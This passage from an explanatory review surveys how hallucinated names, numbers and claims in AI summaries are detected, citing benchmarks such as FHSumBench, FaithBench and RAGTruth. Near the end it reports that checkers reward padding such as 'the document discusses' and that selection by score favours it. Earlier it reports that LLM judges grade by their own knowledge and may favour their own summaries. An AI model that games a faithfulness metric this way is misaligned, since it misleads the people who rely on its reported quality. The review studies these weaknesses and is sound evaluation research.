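Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often such errors occur, using GPT-4o to run four splitters on answers by Microsoft Copilot. Depending on the splitter, 89% to 99% of the extracted claims followed from the original text and its context. Splitters also leave out details, which the judge then cannot check. VeriScore was one of the two splitters whose claims most often followed from the text, but it captured only 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify.

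Faulty splits may do less damage in practice. A manual check of 120 splits in *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11. Correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average across the sample.

### One verdict on the whole summary

The simpler approach is to give a language model the source and the summary in one prompt and ask whether the source supports everything in the summary. The prompt can include a few worked examples. FaithJudge, for instance, uses other summaries of the same source in which people have marked the errors.

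This takes one model call. The *Ragas* method takes two, however many claims there are. Checking each claim separately takes one call per claim plus at least one to split the summary into claims, so the six claims in the clinic summary need seven or more. The source also has to be sent again with each claim. Checking 30 claims against a 5,000-token source means sending 150,000 tokens of source text instead of 5,000, unless the program retrieves only the relevant passages, as Min and colleagues did. Tang and colleagues found in *MiniCheck* that splitting single sentences multiplied the cost by two to four without consistently improving accuracy.

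The two approaches tend to miss different errors. A single verdict can overlook one false detail in a long, otherwise correct summary. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, saw this with HHEM, which also gives one score per summary but is a trained classifier, not an LLM judge. It caught 32% of the hallucinated summaries in their test. When they had it score smaller segments against matching parts of the source, and failed the summary if any segment scored low, it caught 53% to 54%, but the share of good summaries it passed fell from 79% to 69%.

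Claim-by-claim checking can miss errors in how claims are connected. The summary sentence "Nine patients dropped out because Dr Reed led the trial" might be split into "Nine patients dropped out" and "Dr Reed led the trial". The source supports both claims, so the sentence passes even though the summary invented the causal link between them.

Judging claim by claim is also poor at catching omissions. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a reference answer and a candidate containing only about half of it. The correct label was "partially supported". GPT-4.1 chose that label for 16% of these candidates when it split them into claims, and for about 46% when it used a rubric for the whole answer. Splitting the *reference* and checking that the candidate covered each part raised this to 87%. On answers that contradicted the reference,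 splitting the candidate worked at least as well as the rubric for all four judges. The weakness with omissions therefore matters little to someone looking only for unsupported content.

### FHSumBench: true and false additions

"In England" is harder for a judge to catch than "Mark Hill", because the judge has to notice that a true statement is missing from the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark FHSumBench around this difficulty in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They took correct summaries of news articles, used a program to find the names in them, and inserted a short description after a name. The description was either right ("Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom") or belonged to something else ("Belfast, a city in America"). The benchmark has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one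 and 425 with none.

The judge has to decide separately whether the summary is faithful to the source and whether it is factually correct. A true addition should therefore come out as unfaithful but factual. Qi and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that included three worked examples and one that added "Think step by step". They also tried three ways of retrieving evidence. The figures below are the percentages of summaries that GPT-4o labelled correctly:

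| How GPT-4o judged | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41 | 95 | 51 |
| Three worked examples | 47 | 89 | 48 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22 | 94 | 73 |
| Background facts added to the prompt | 25 | 97 | 68 |
| Source passages and facts retrieved together for each claim | 48 | 83 | 48 |
| Source passages first, then facts for what is missing | 44 | 83 | 65 |

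False additions were easy to spot, but every method mislabelled more than half of the true ones. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning improved results on unaltered summaries but made them much worse on true additions. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the errors made with that prompt. In 63% of them, GPT-4o reported no hallucination because it relied on information from outside the source or treated the added words as faithful.

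One of their examples closely resembles the "in England" case. A summary called Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom", but the article did not. The step-by-step judge labelled the phrase factual but irrelevant to the study in the article, and then labelled the summary faithful. With background facts added to the prompt, GPT-4o again labelled the summary faithful. The two methods that also retrieved source passages split the summary into four claims, one of which was "Scotland is a home nation of the United Kingdom", and both labelled that claim correctly.

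Larger judges were not reliably better. Qi and colleagues ran seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With the plain prompt, average accuracy over the three groups of summaries rose from 26% for the smallest model to 63% at 7 billion parameters, and was still 63% at 72 billion. On true additions, accuracy fell from 34% at 7 billion to 18% at 72 billion. A larger model has probably learned more about places like Scotland, which may make it more likely to accept a true description without checking the source.

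FHSumBench is artificial in that every addition is a descriptive phrase placed after a name, whereas real summaries add content in many ways. The retrieved "facts" were also not independent, because Wikidata covered only 36% of the names and Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the descriptions. A check of 50 descriptions found 94% of them accurate.

### FaithLens: a small checker that explains its verdicts

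A judge's explanation can help a reader find the error, but large general models are expensive to run on every summary. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. Given a source and a claim, it writes out its reasoning, an explanation for the user, and a verdict of faithful or hallucinated.

They began with about 52,000 existing examples that had labels but no explanations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, wrote the reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict for each one. Three filters then reduced the set to 28,000:

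- The verdict had to match the existing label.
- The explanation had to make the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more confident in the correct label.
- The example had to help that model with at least half of a varied set of test cases, so that the training data would not consist mainly of one kind of error.

After training on this set, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried many answers and a program rewarded the better ones. An answer earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if the untrained Llama model also reached the correct verdict when given the explanation. The idea is that an explanation good enough to lead a weaker model to the correct verdict is probably clear and informative.

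Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 12 datasets of claims paired with sources. They scored it with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the faithful and hallucinated classes.

| Checker | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |

The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but the cost differs about 150-fold. Results also varied by type of text, and GPT-5.2 led 87.9 to 84.9 on summaries of CNN/DM articles. Splitting the claims further changed the average of every checker in the study by half a point or less.

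The evidence on the explanations is weaker. GPT-4.1 gave FaithLens's explanations 90.4 out of 100 and GPT-5.2's 94.4, but it graded only explanations that came with a correct verdict. People who compared explanations in 120 cases found FaithLens's more helpful than GPT-4o's in 43% of them, less helpful in 13%, and equally helpful in the rest. The reward encourages explanations that lead another model to the correct verdict, but these don't necessarily show how FaithLens reached its own, and a wrong verdict could still come with a convincing explanation.

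### When the judge relies on its own knowledge

In the earlier example, a news item misnamed the album "1989" as "1988". A judge that has learned the real title may pass a summary that corrects the title without saying so and fail one that repeats the source faithfully. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a similar problem in grading answers to questions. When the experimenters swapped the reference answer for a different one, judges often graded by their own knowledge instead of the reference. The problem almost vanished when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges could evidently follow the grading instructions when the reference didn't contradict their knowledge.

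*Task Matters* (2025) measures how well GPT-4o's grading agrees with people's, using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human annotator and 0.90 between human annotators. Some of the disagreements arose because GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge. The paper suggests that this bias may be worse in newer models, but it infers this from a related test of conflicts between a supplied text and a model's knowledge, in which GPT-5.2 showed the steepest drop. The grading experiment itself used GPT-4o.

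Other information in the prompt can also affect a judge's verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges that were shown earlier scores gave scores closer to them, even when told to disregard them. A second judge is therefore more useful if its prompt doesn't include the first judge's verdict.

Using the same model to write and judge a summary creates another risk. If the model wrote "in England" because it had learned where Leeds is, that same knowledge could lead it to accept the phrase when judging. A false belief would get through in the same way. The model is less likely to accept an invented spokesman, because no model has learned anything about this Mark Hill. The high scores for false additions in FHSumBench are consistent with this. These studies contain little direct evidence that judges favour their own summaries.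 In one of Zhang's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own answers in half the cases, and Zhang could not rule out that it favoured them.

A common precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the summary, or judges from several companies, as the FACTS Grounding benchmark does. This should reduce any preference a judge has for its own style. It helps less with beliefs the models share, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

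## How are invented names, numbers and dates found and kept out?

Names, numbers and dates are the easiest parts of a summary to check by program, because the program can search the source for each one without judging a whole claim. Models can get them wrong even when given the right information. According to *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a model may cite the right dataset and still give the wrong figure. The paper mentions an experiment in which a model given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to another value.

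### Searching the source for each name

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed the simplest check. A standard program called a named-entity tagger finds the names in the summary $h$, and the score is the share of them that also occur in the source $s$:

$$\text{precision}_{\text{source}} = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}$$

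In the clinic summary, a tagger should find four names: Anna Reed, Leeds, England and Mark Hill. Only Anna Reed and Leeds appear in the source, so the score is 50%. The check correctly flags Mark Hill but also flags "England", which is harmless. It misses "90 patients" because Nan and colleagues leave out dates, times and numbers, which vary too much in form to match easily.

The check also ignores what the summary says about a name. "Anna Reed dropped out of the trial" and "said spokeswoman Anna Reed" both score 100%. Nan and colleagues note that this kind of error is much harder to identify and leave it to future work.

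A name counts as matched if any part of it, apart from words like "the", appears in the source. This allows for shortened names, so "Barack Obama" matches a source that has only "Obama". The same rule would also pass "Nigel Goldsmith", the invented politician from the XSum study, because the article was about Zac Goldsmith.

Stricter matching causes false alarms instead. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) examined 145 entities from CNN/DM summaries that had no exact match in the source. Their percentages imply that about 86 were in the source in another form, such as a misspelling or a date in a different format. About 17 more could be inferred from the source, which leaves about 42 hallucinations. Most of the entities flagged by an exact search would therefore have been false alarms.

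*Hallucination or Creativity* (2026), a study of AI-written stories about scientific papers, found similar false alarms. The name check flagged "AI" when the source paper only spelled the term out, and mistook capitalised metaphors for names. An LLM judge handled paraphrase better, but sometimes reported an entity as invented when the source paper explicitly supported it.

Nan and colleagues also used their check to clean training data. Only 79% of the names in XSum's reference summaries occur in the article, compared with 97% for CNN/DM. They removed every reference sentence with an unmatched name, which eliminated about a third of the XSum examples, and trained the summariser BART on the rest. The share of names in BART's summaries with a match in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1, the single-word measure, barely changed (45.6 to 45.4). They tested only on articles that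 had passed the same filter, so the figures leave out the articles most likely to lead a model to invent names.

### Matching numbers and dates

Numbers need more flexible matching because a good summary may round them or add them up. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, accept a number if it passes any of four tests:

- It is the same number in another format, such as "2,500" and "2.5K".
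- It is within 5% of a number in the source, to allow for rounding.
- It follows from the source by arithmetic. If the source gives sales of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion for two quarters, the summary may give $2.5 billion for the half-year.
- It is the same date in another form, such as "last Tuesday" and the calendar date.

Each allowance can let errors through. The clinic treated 40 patients, but "41 patients" would pass because it is within 5%. The arithmetic test should accept that 31 patients stayed in the trial, since 40 minus 9 is 31, but a carelessly written one would also accept "49 patients", the sum of 40 and 9. Years need a separate rule because 1950 and 2020 differ by less than 4%.

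CHI combines its number score with scores for entities and for relations between them. Across 16 summarisers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgements, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE's. But CHI needs a reference summary and, like ROUGE, can give a summary credit for an unsupported detail if the reference contains it too.

"The clinic treated nine patients" would pass all four tests because "nine" appears in the source. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a stricter check for summaries of patient records, which compares values and units only when they describe the same attribute of the same entity. It would compare the number of patients treated in the summary with the number treated in the source, not with the number who dropped out. The check only works if the program correctly identifies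 what each number describes, and in medicine it must also recognise different terms for the same condition.

### Which of the unsupported names are true?

Searching the source for names does not separate true additions from false ones, so it treats "England" and "Mark Hill" alike. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) tried to separate them in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* by measuring how probable each entity is with and without the source.

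They hide the entity and ask a language model how likely it is to fill the gap, given only the rest of the summary. This is the prior probability. A second model, trained on articles paired with their summaries, answers the same question with the source in view, which gives the posterior probability. For a name of several tokens, the probabilities of the tokens are multiplied together. If an entity is false, seeing the source should do little to make it more likely. The clinic summary might give these (invented) values:

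| Entity | Prior | Posterior | In the source? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Reed | 0.0001 | 0.9 | Yes | supported |
| England | 0.5 | 0.8 | No | true addition |
| Mark Hill | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | No | false addition |

A simple classifier then looks up the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and goes by their labels.

Cao and colleagues used BART to summarise 800 XSum articles, then labelled all 2,838 entities in the summaries by hand, checking Wikipedia and Google where necessary. The source supported about 68% of the entities. About 30% were hallucinated, meaning the source did not support them. Of these, 441 (15.5% of all entities) were true, and 421 (14.8%) were either false or impossible to confirm. In one of the true cases, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker" and the summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

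The remaining 55 entities came from the source but were used wrongly, such as a number that belonged to a different event. Cao and colleagues excluded these. If they count as hallucinations too, the share of hallucinations that are true falls to 48%.

The classifier was hardly better than a plain search at deciding whether an entity was supported, with an accuracy of 93.1% against 92.9%. This comparison makes the search look better than it is, because the 55 misused entities it would have missed had been removed from the test. The classifier was better at telling true entities from false ones, scoring 91.0% against 81.3% for a search that treats every missing entity as false.

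Even so, it is not reliable enough to approve additions without a human check. When it sorted entities into three classes (supported, true addition and false addition), it identified only 56% of the false additions. It was right about 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions.

The posterior model also seems to have learned a narrow set of facts. Cao and colleagues trained another version on CNN/DM instead of XSum, and it gave many of the true additions very low probabilities. They concluded that much of the background knowledge came from XSum's training articles. A classifier like this would presumably do worse on people who became known after it was trained, or on jobs that someone new has taken since then.

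### Why another study found mostly false additions

Akani and colleagues got a much less favourable result on CNN/DM. Of the entities that were not in the source in any form, their annotators could infer only 29% from the document and counted the other 71% as hallucinations.

Much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Cao and colleagues asked whether an entity was true, and their annotators could search the web. Akani and colleagues asked whether a reader could infer it from the document with general understanding, such as knowing that New York is in the USA. Under their definition, a true entity that needed more specialised knowledge could count as a hallucination, as "Jean-Claude" easily could.

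XSum's reference summaries add far more information that isn't in the source article than CNN/DM's do, and a model trained on them can learn some of the correct first names and job titles that journalists added. A model trained on CNN/DM learns mostly to copy, so any name it produces from outside the source may be more likely to be a mistake.

Akani and colleagues also used a small sample of 290 entities from 50 summaries, and only about 59 of those entities were not in the source. With so few, the 29% could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction. Neither study gives a rate that applies to summaries in general.

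Searching the source for each entity misses those that appear there but are used incorrectly. In Akani and colleagues' sample, these made up about 10% of the summary entities that were in the source, or roughly 23, compared with 42 hallucinated ones. The researchers deliberately picked summaries with entities that lacked an exact match. In ordinary CNN/DM summaries, where entities from outside the source are rare, misused names may well be the more common error. On XSum, the 55 entities that Cao and colleagues set aside were only about 3% of those taken from the source, so the rate of misuse is also uncertain.

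### Herman: checking quantities and choosing again

A check can also help choose a better summary before anyone reads it. Beam search produces several candidates, and normally the most probable one is used. Herman, a system described in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020), instead picks the candidate whose quantities look best supported by the source. It covers dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "third", and plain numbers.

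Herman is a small neural network that reads an article and a candidate summary, labels each word of a quantity as verified or unverified, and scores the whole summary. Its verified training examples are BBC summary sentences from the XSum dataset. The unverified examples are copies that replace a quantity with another of the same type from the article, so "The clinic treated 40 patients" might become "The clinic treated nine patients".

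This repeats FactCC's number swap and has the same blind spot for numbers from outside the source. The "verified" examples are also doubtful. Although 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 16% of those in the test set had one that also appeared in the article. Herman must therefore have learned to accept many numbers it could not check. It labelled about 80% of test summaries correctly, but the same procedure produced the test labels.

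Choosing among BART's candidate summaries by Herman's score raised ROUGE-1 from 44.57 to 44.79. Choosing the shortest candidate raised it more, to 45.40, but those summaries contained fewer quantities (0.69 on average, compared with 0.92).

Three volunteers also compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring Herman's choice in 12 and the original in 7. This is weak evidence for Herman, because tossing a coin for each of the 19 pairs would favour it in 12 or more about 18% of the time. In one of the failures, the article and the original summary gave the age of a girl killed in a crash as three, but Herman chose a summary that gave her age as six.

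### Choosing the summary with the least entity risk

Akani and colleagues select among candidates with a simpler score, the named entity hallucination risk (NEHR). For a document $d$ and a summary $s$, it is the percentage of the summary's entities that the document lacks:

$$\text{NEHR}(d, s) = \left(1 - \frac{|\text{entities in both } d \text{ and } s|}{|\text{entities in } s|}\right) \times 100$$

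This is one minus the measure of Nan and colleagues, except that it also counts quantities as entities. Three of the clinic summary's five entities (England, 90 and Mark Hill) are missing from the source, so its NEHR is 60%.

The method generates 77 summaries of each document, using beam search and several kinds of sampling. It keeps those with the lowest NEHR and, from these, picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Rules for recognising alternative forms of a name reduce false alarms.

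| | CNN/DM, beam search | CNN/DM, lowest NEHR | XSum, beam search | XSum, lowest NEHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average NEHR (%) | 0.5 | 0.003 | 27.67 | 6.92 |
| Summaries with an entity from outside the source (%) | 3.86 | 0.035 | 52.48 | 21.49 |
| ROUGE-1 | 43.74 | 42.19 | 45.32 | 40.16 |

Most of the drop in ROUGE comes from the way the candidates were chosen, rather than from avoiding unsupported entities. Picking the most probable of the 77 summaries, without considering entities, gave 41.99 on CNN/DM and 40.26 on XSum. Adding the NEHR rule hardly changed either score.

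Selection can't help if every candidate has an unsupported entity, as happened with about a fifth of the XSum articles. The low NEHR figures also don't prove that the summaries were more accurate, because the method minimises NEHR. A human check covered only ten XSum articles. After discussion, two annotators judged 62% of the entities correct in the selected summaries and 49% in the beam-search ones. Before the discussion, one of them had found no difference.

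### FROST: planning the entities first

Herman and NEHR can only choose among finished summaries. FROST, by Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, removes unsupported entities before the model writes the summary. (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead uses probes of the model's internal activity to flag invented entities token by token.)

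In training, each reference summary has a list of its names, dates and numbers placed in front of it, in order. The model learns to write the list first and then a summary that fits it. When it summarises a new document, a program can step in between the two:

1. The model writes its list, which for the clinic report might be "Anna Reed, Leeds, England, 90, Mark Hill".
2. The program deletes every entity, or part of one, that the source doesn't contain. That leaves "Anna Reed, Leeds".
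3. The model continues from the shortened list and might write "Dr Anna Reed led a trial at a clinic in Leeds."

The program deletes the correct "England" along with the invented spokesman. Because it only deletes entities, it also removes the wrong number of patients, 90, without replacing it with the 40 given in the source.

Deleting parts of names deals with the "Nigel Goldsmith" problem. In one example, about a footballer's move from Falkirk to Walsall, the model planned "Liam Leahy", whose real name was Luke Leahy, and "two", for a two-year deal. The program removed "Liam" and "two", and the new summary was "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer." This removed the wrong first name, but the summary now includes a new detail, the free transfer, that a list of entities can't control.

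Narayan and colleagues also trained a version on only those XSum examples whose reference entities all occur in the article. People rated the faithfulness of the summaries from 1 to 5, for 50 articles that contained all the entities in the BBC's sentence and 50 that didn't:

| Training data | Unsupported entities deleted? | Article has all the reference's entities | Article lacks some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
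| All of XSum | No | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| All of XSum | Yes | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| Filtered XSum | No | 4.19 | 3.55 |
| Filtered XSum | Yes | 4.41 | 3.85 |

Deleting entities made no real difference on the easier articles when the model had trained on all of XSum. On the harder ones, it raised the rating by 0.22, which was not statistically significant on its own. Filtering the training data helped about as much, and doing both improved significantly on the original model.

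Some unsupported entities remained in the summaries even after the deletions, because the model tends to follow the list but isn't forced to. On the harder articles, the share of entities found in the source rose from 36% to 75% for the model trained on all of XSum, and reached 83% with filtered training.

*A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (Narayan, Simões and colleagues, 2022) later tested the deletion step on both datasets, using the model trained on unfiltered data. The human ratings, this time from 1 to 4, cover 50 articles per dataset whose reference summaries contained entities missing from the article.

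| | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 2.63 | 2.78 | 47.80 | 44.94 |
| CNN/DM | 3.74 | 3.94 | 45.11 | 45.08 |

The deletions barely lowered ROUGE scores on CNN/DM. On XSum they lowered ROUGE-1 by nearly three points, but the 2021 results suggest that this is mostly a fault of the references. ROUGE-1 went from 45.08 to 44.97 for articles that contained all the reference's entities, and from 49.02 to 44.93 for articles that didn't. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from articles where matching the BBC's sentence meant supplying a name, number or date that the article didn't contain. On those articles, the people who rated overall quality preferred the summaries with the deletions, by 3.13 to 2.81 out of 5.

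## How often are the checkers wrong?

Researchers usually test a checker by comparing its verdicts with people's labels for the same summaries. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the main types of checker this way on four datasets. The most accurate was GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step and given no labelled examples. Its balanced accuracy averaged 77.4%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect checker scores 100%.

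### Results on four datasets

The datasets differ in age and difficulty. The part of AggreFact that Tamber and colleagues used contains summaries by pre-ChatGPT systems such as BART. The summaries in RAGTruth and TofuEval come from early chat models, including GPT-3.5, and those in TofuEval cover meetings. FaithBench consists of hard cases.

The datasets also differ in what counts as an error. *RAGTruth* (2024) labels true information as hallucinated if the source doesn't mention it, so "in England" would be an error there. For FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues left out the summaries labelled benign or questionable. The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, for checkers that judged each summary as a whole:

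| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, step-by-step prompt | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
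| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |

No checker was best on all four datasets. Changing the prompt moved o3-mini's score by about six points on both TofuEval and FaithBench, but in opposite directions, so a prompt that works well on one kind of text may not suit another. HHEM-2.1-Open, the smallest model in the comparison, beat several larger ones, but it scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth even though Vectara had trained it partly on other examples from that dataset.

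Splitting summaries into claims helped the weaker checkers but not the stronger ones. AlignScore's average rose from 58.3% to 65.2%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's fell from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o, using a different prompt, averaged 73.0% when it judged lists of claims.

### Why FaithBench scores are so low

The highest score on FaithBench in this comparison was o3-mini's 68.8%. Bao and colleagues chose FaithBench's articles using five checkers: TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, an entailment model called True-NLI, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They shortlisted articles where the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport.

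This selection guarantees low scores for the five checkers. If they split three to two over a summary, two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 40% or 60%. Most summaries that all five would have judged correctly never entered the dataset. Checkers that played no part in the selection also did badly, probably because they learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. The selection also tends to exclude summaries that all five got wrong, so FaithBench isn't a collection of the hardest cases.

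Bao and colleagues' own best result was lower, at 62.3%, partly because they used the labels differently. They took the most severe label that any annotator gave, and counted questionable summaries as bad and benign ones as good. Tamber and colleagues used the majority label and dropped the questionable and benign summaries, which left clearer cases.

Most of the checkers' mistakes were missed errors rather than false alarms. For nine of the 13 checkers, over 70% of mistakes were passing a summary that contained an unwanted hallucination. The MiniCheck models were more cautious. These misses made up 42% of one MiniCheck model's mistakes, but false alarms on consistent summaries made up 24% to 30% of the MiniCheck models' mistakes.

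### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues got much better results on FaithBench by giving the judge annotated examples. Their method, FaithJudge, adds other summaries of the same article to the prompt, along with the passages that people marked as hallucinated, the relevant parts of the source, and the labels. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, so the prompt includes nine annotated ones when the judge assesses the tenth.

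Balanced accuracy rose to 84.0% with o3-mini as the judge. o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 bad summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 good ones (87%). GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the same method, and majority votes among several models did no better than o3-mini alone. Adding more annotated summaries to the prompt helped the judge catch more errors but also produced slightly more false alarms.

The examples help because models tend to make errors at the same places in an article. If annotators have already marked "said spokesman Mark Hill" as invented in one summary of the clinic report, that is a strong hint that any other spokesman named in a summary of it is invented too. The examples help less with an error that no earlier summary contained.

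FaithJudge relies on human annotations of other summaries of the same document, so it can't check a summary of a document that nobody has annotated summaries for. Creating those annotations would take longer than checking the new summary by hand. The method therefore suits ranking models on a fixed set of articles, where the same annotations can be reused for every model tested later.

Borderline content remained difficult to judge. When Tamber and colleagues also counted benign and questionable summaries as bad, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for an ordinary prompt. In a version with three possible verdicts, the judge labelled only 10 of 84 benign summaries as benign and 51 as fully consistent.

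### Mistakes in the human labels

These scores assume that the human labels are right. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench, and *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) cites a finding that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels are wrong. With 6% of labels wrong, a perfect checker would score 94% in plain accuracy, and differences of a point or two between good checkers would mean little.

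RAGTruth appears to have a bigger problem, with many hallucinations left unmarked. RAGTruth++, hosted on the company Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus* page, relabels 408 of its answers. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed each answer independently, and the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger set of 2,675 answers themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels gave. The original labels therefore penalise careful checkers, because correctly flagging an unmarked error counts as a false alarm.

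The checker, also called RT4CHART, compares each claim first with short overlapping chunks of the source and then with the whole source. On RAGTruth++ it caught 71.8% of the bad answers, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were bad, for an F1 of 0.776. The best rival scored 0.424. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026), a page of benchmark results, lists that rival as Vectara's checker. Every answer Vectara's checker flagged was bad, but it caught only 26.9% of the bad ones.

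F1 may exaggerate the gap. A checker that flags every answer has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that are bad. It would beat 0.424 if more than 27% of the answers were bad, and 0.776 if more than 63% were. With 865 marked hallucinations in 408 answers, the share could well be high. Balanced accuracy would be more informative because a checker that flags everything always gets 50%.

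### Hard cases and empty sentences

A checker can also get the right answer for a poor reason. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They called a summary easy if this classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. "The Leeds clinic treated nine patients in March" would probably be hard, because every word appears in the source.

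All six checkers tested did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. SummaC-Conv and QuestEval, a question-based checker, got much worse as soon as the surface features became less helpful. AlignScore, MiniCheck, a trained model called UniEval, and GPT-4o-mini used as a judge declined less on summaries of medium difficulty but still did poorly on the hard ones. The drop may be somewhat exaggerated, since a summary with a wrong human label is also likely to end up in the hard group.

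Ramprasad and Wallace then tested what raises a score. They took summaries in which people had found an error and made the smallest edit that corrected it. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores rose little or not at all after the correction. For most of the trained checkers, leaving the error in and adding a random sentence from the source raised the score about as much as correcting the error did.

Even a sentence with no content could raise a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace searched the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs and arrived at the phrase "the document discusses". On its own, this phrase outscored real summaries by more than 0.2 on average with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending either the phrase or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15. That was comparable to the gain from correcting an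 error, and often larger than the score gap between summaries by large and small language models.

Averaging over sentences explains some of this. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for a false statement about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49 after the phrase was added, about what averaging would give if the empty sentence scored close to 1. But averaging alone can't explain why AlignScore's score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Even if the added sentence scored 1, the average would be only 0.67, so the addition must also have raised the original sentence's score.

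If a checker gives padded summaries higher scores, a program that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour padding, even if nobody intends to cheat. Checking the lowest-scoring sentence as well as the average would remove part of this incentive.

The empty phrases barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace altered documents to state something false, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered documents, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in only 0.2% of cases.

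### Rewording summaries of long documents

A reworded summary with the same meaning should get the same score. Mujahid and colleagues tested this on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms, using a narrower vocabulary, shortening it, rewriting it with negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

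The scores changed most on the court judgments. These are the averages for the original summaries and four of the edits:

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC, plain average | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
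| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

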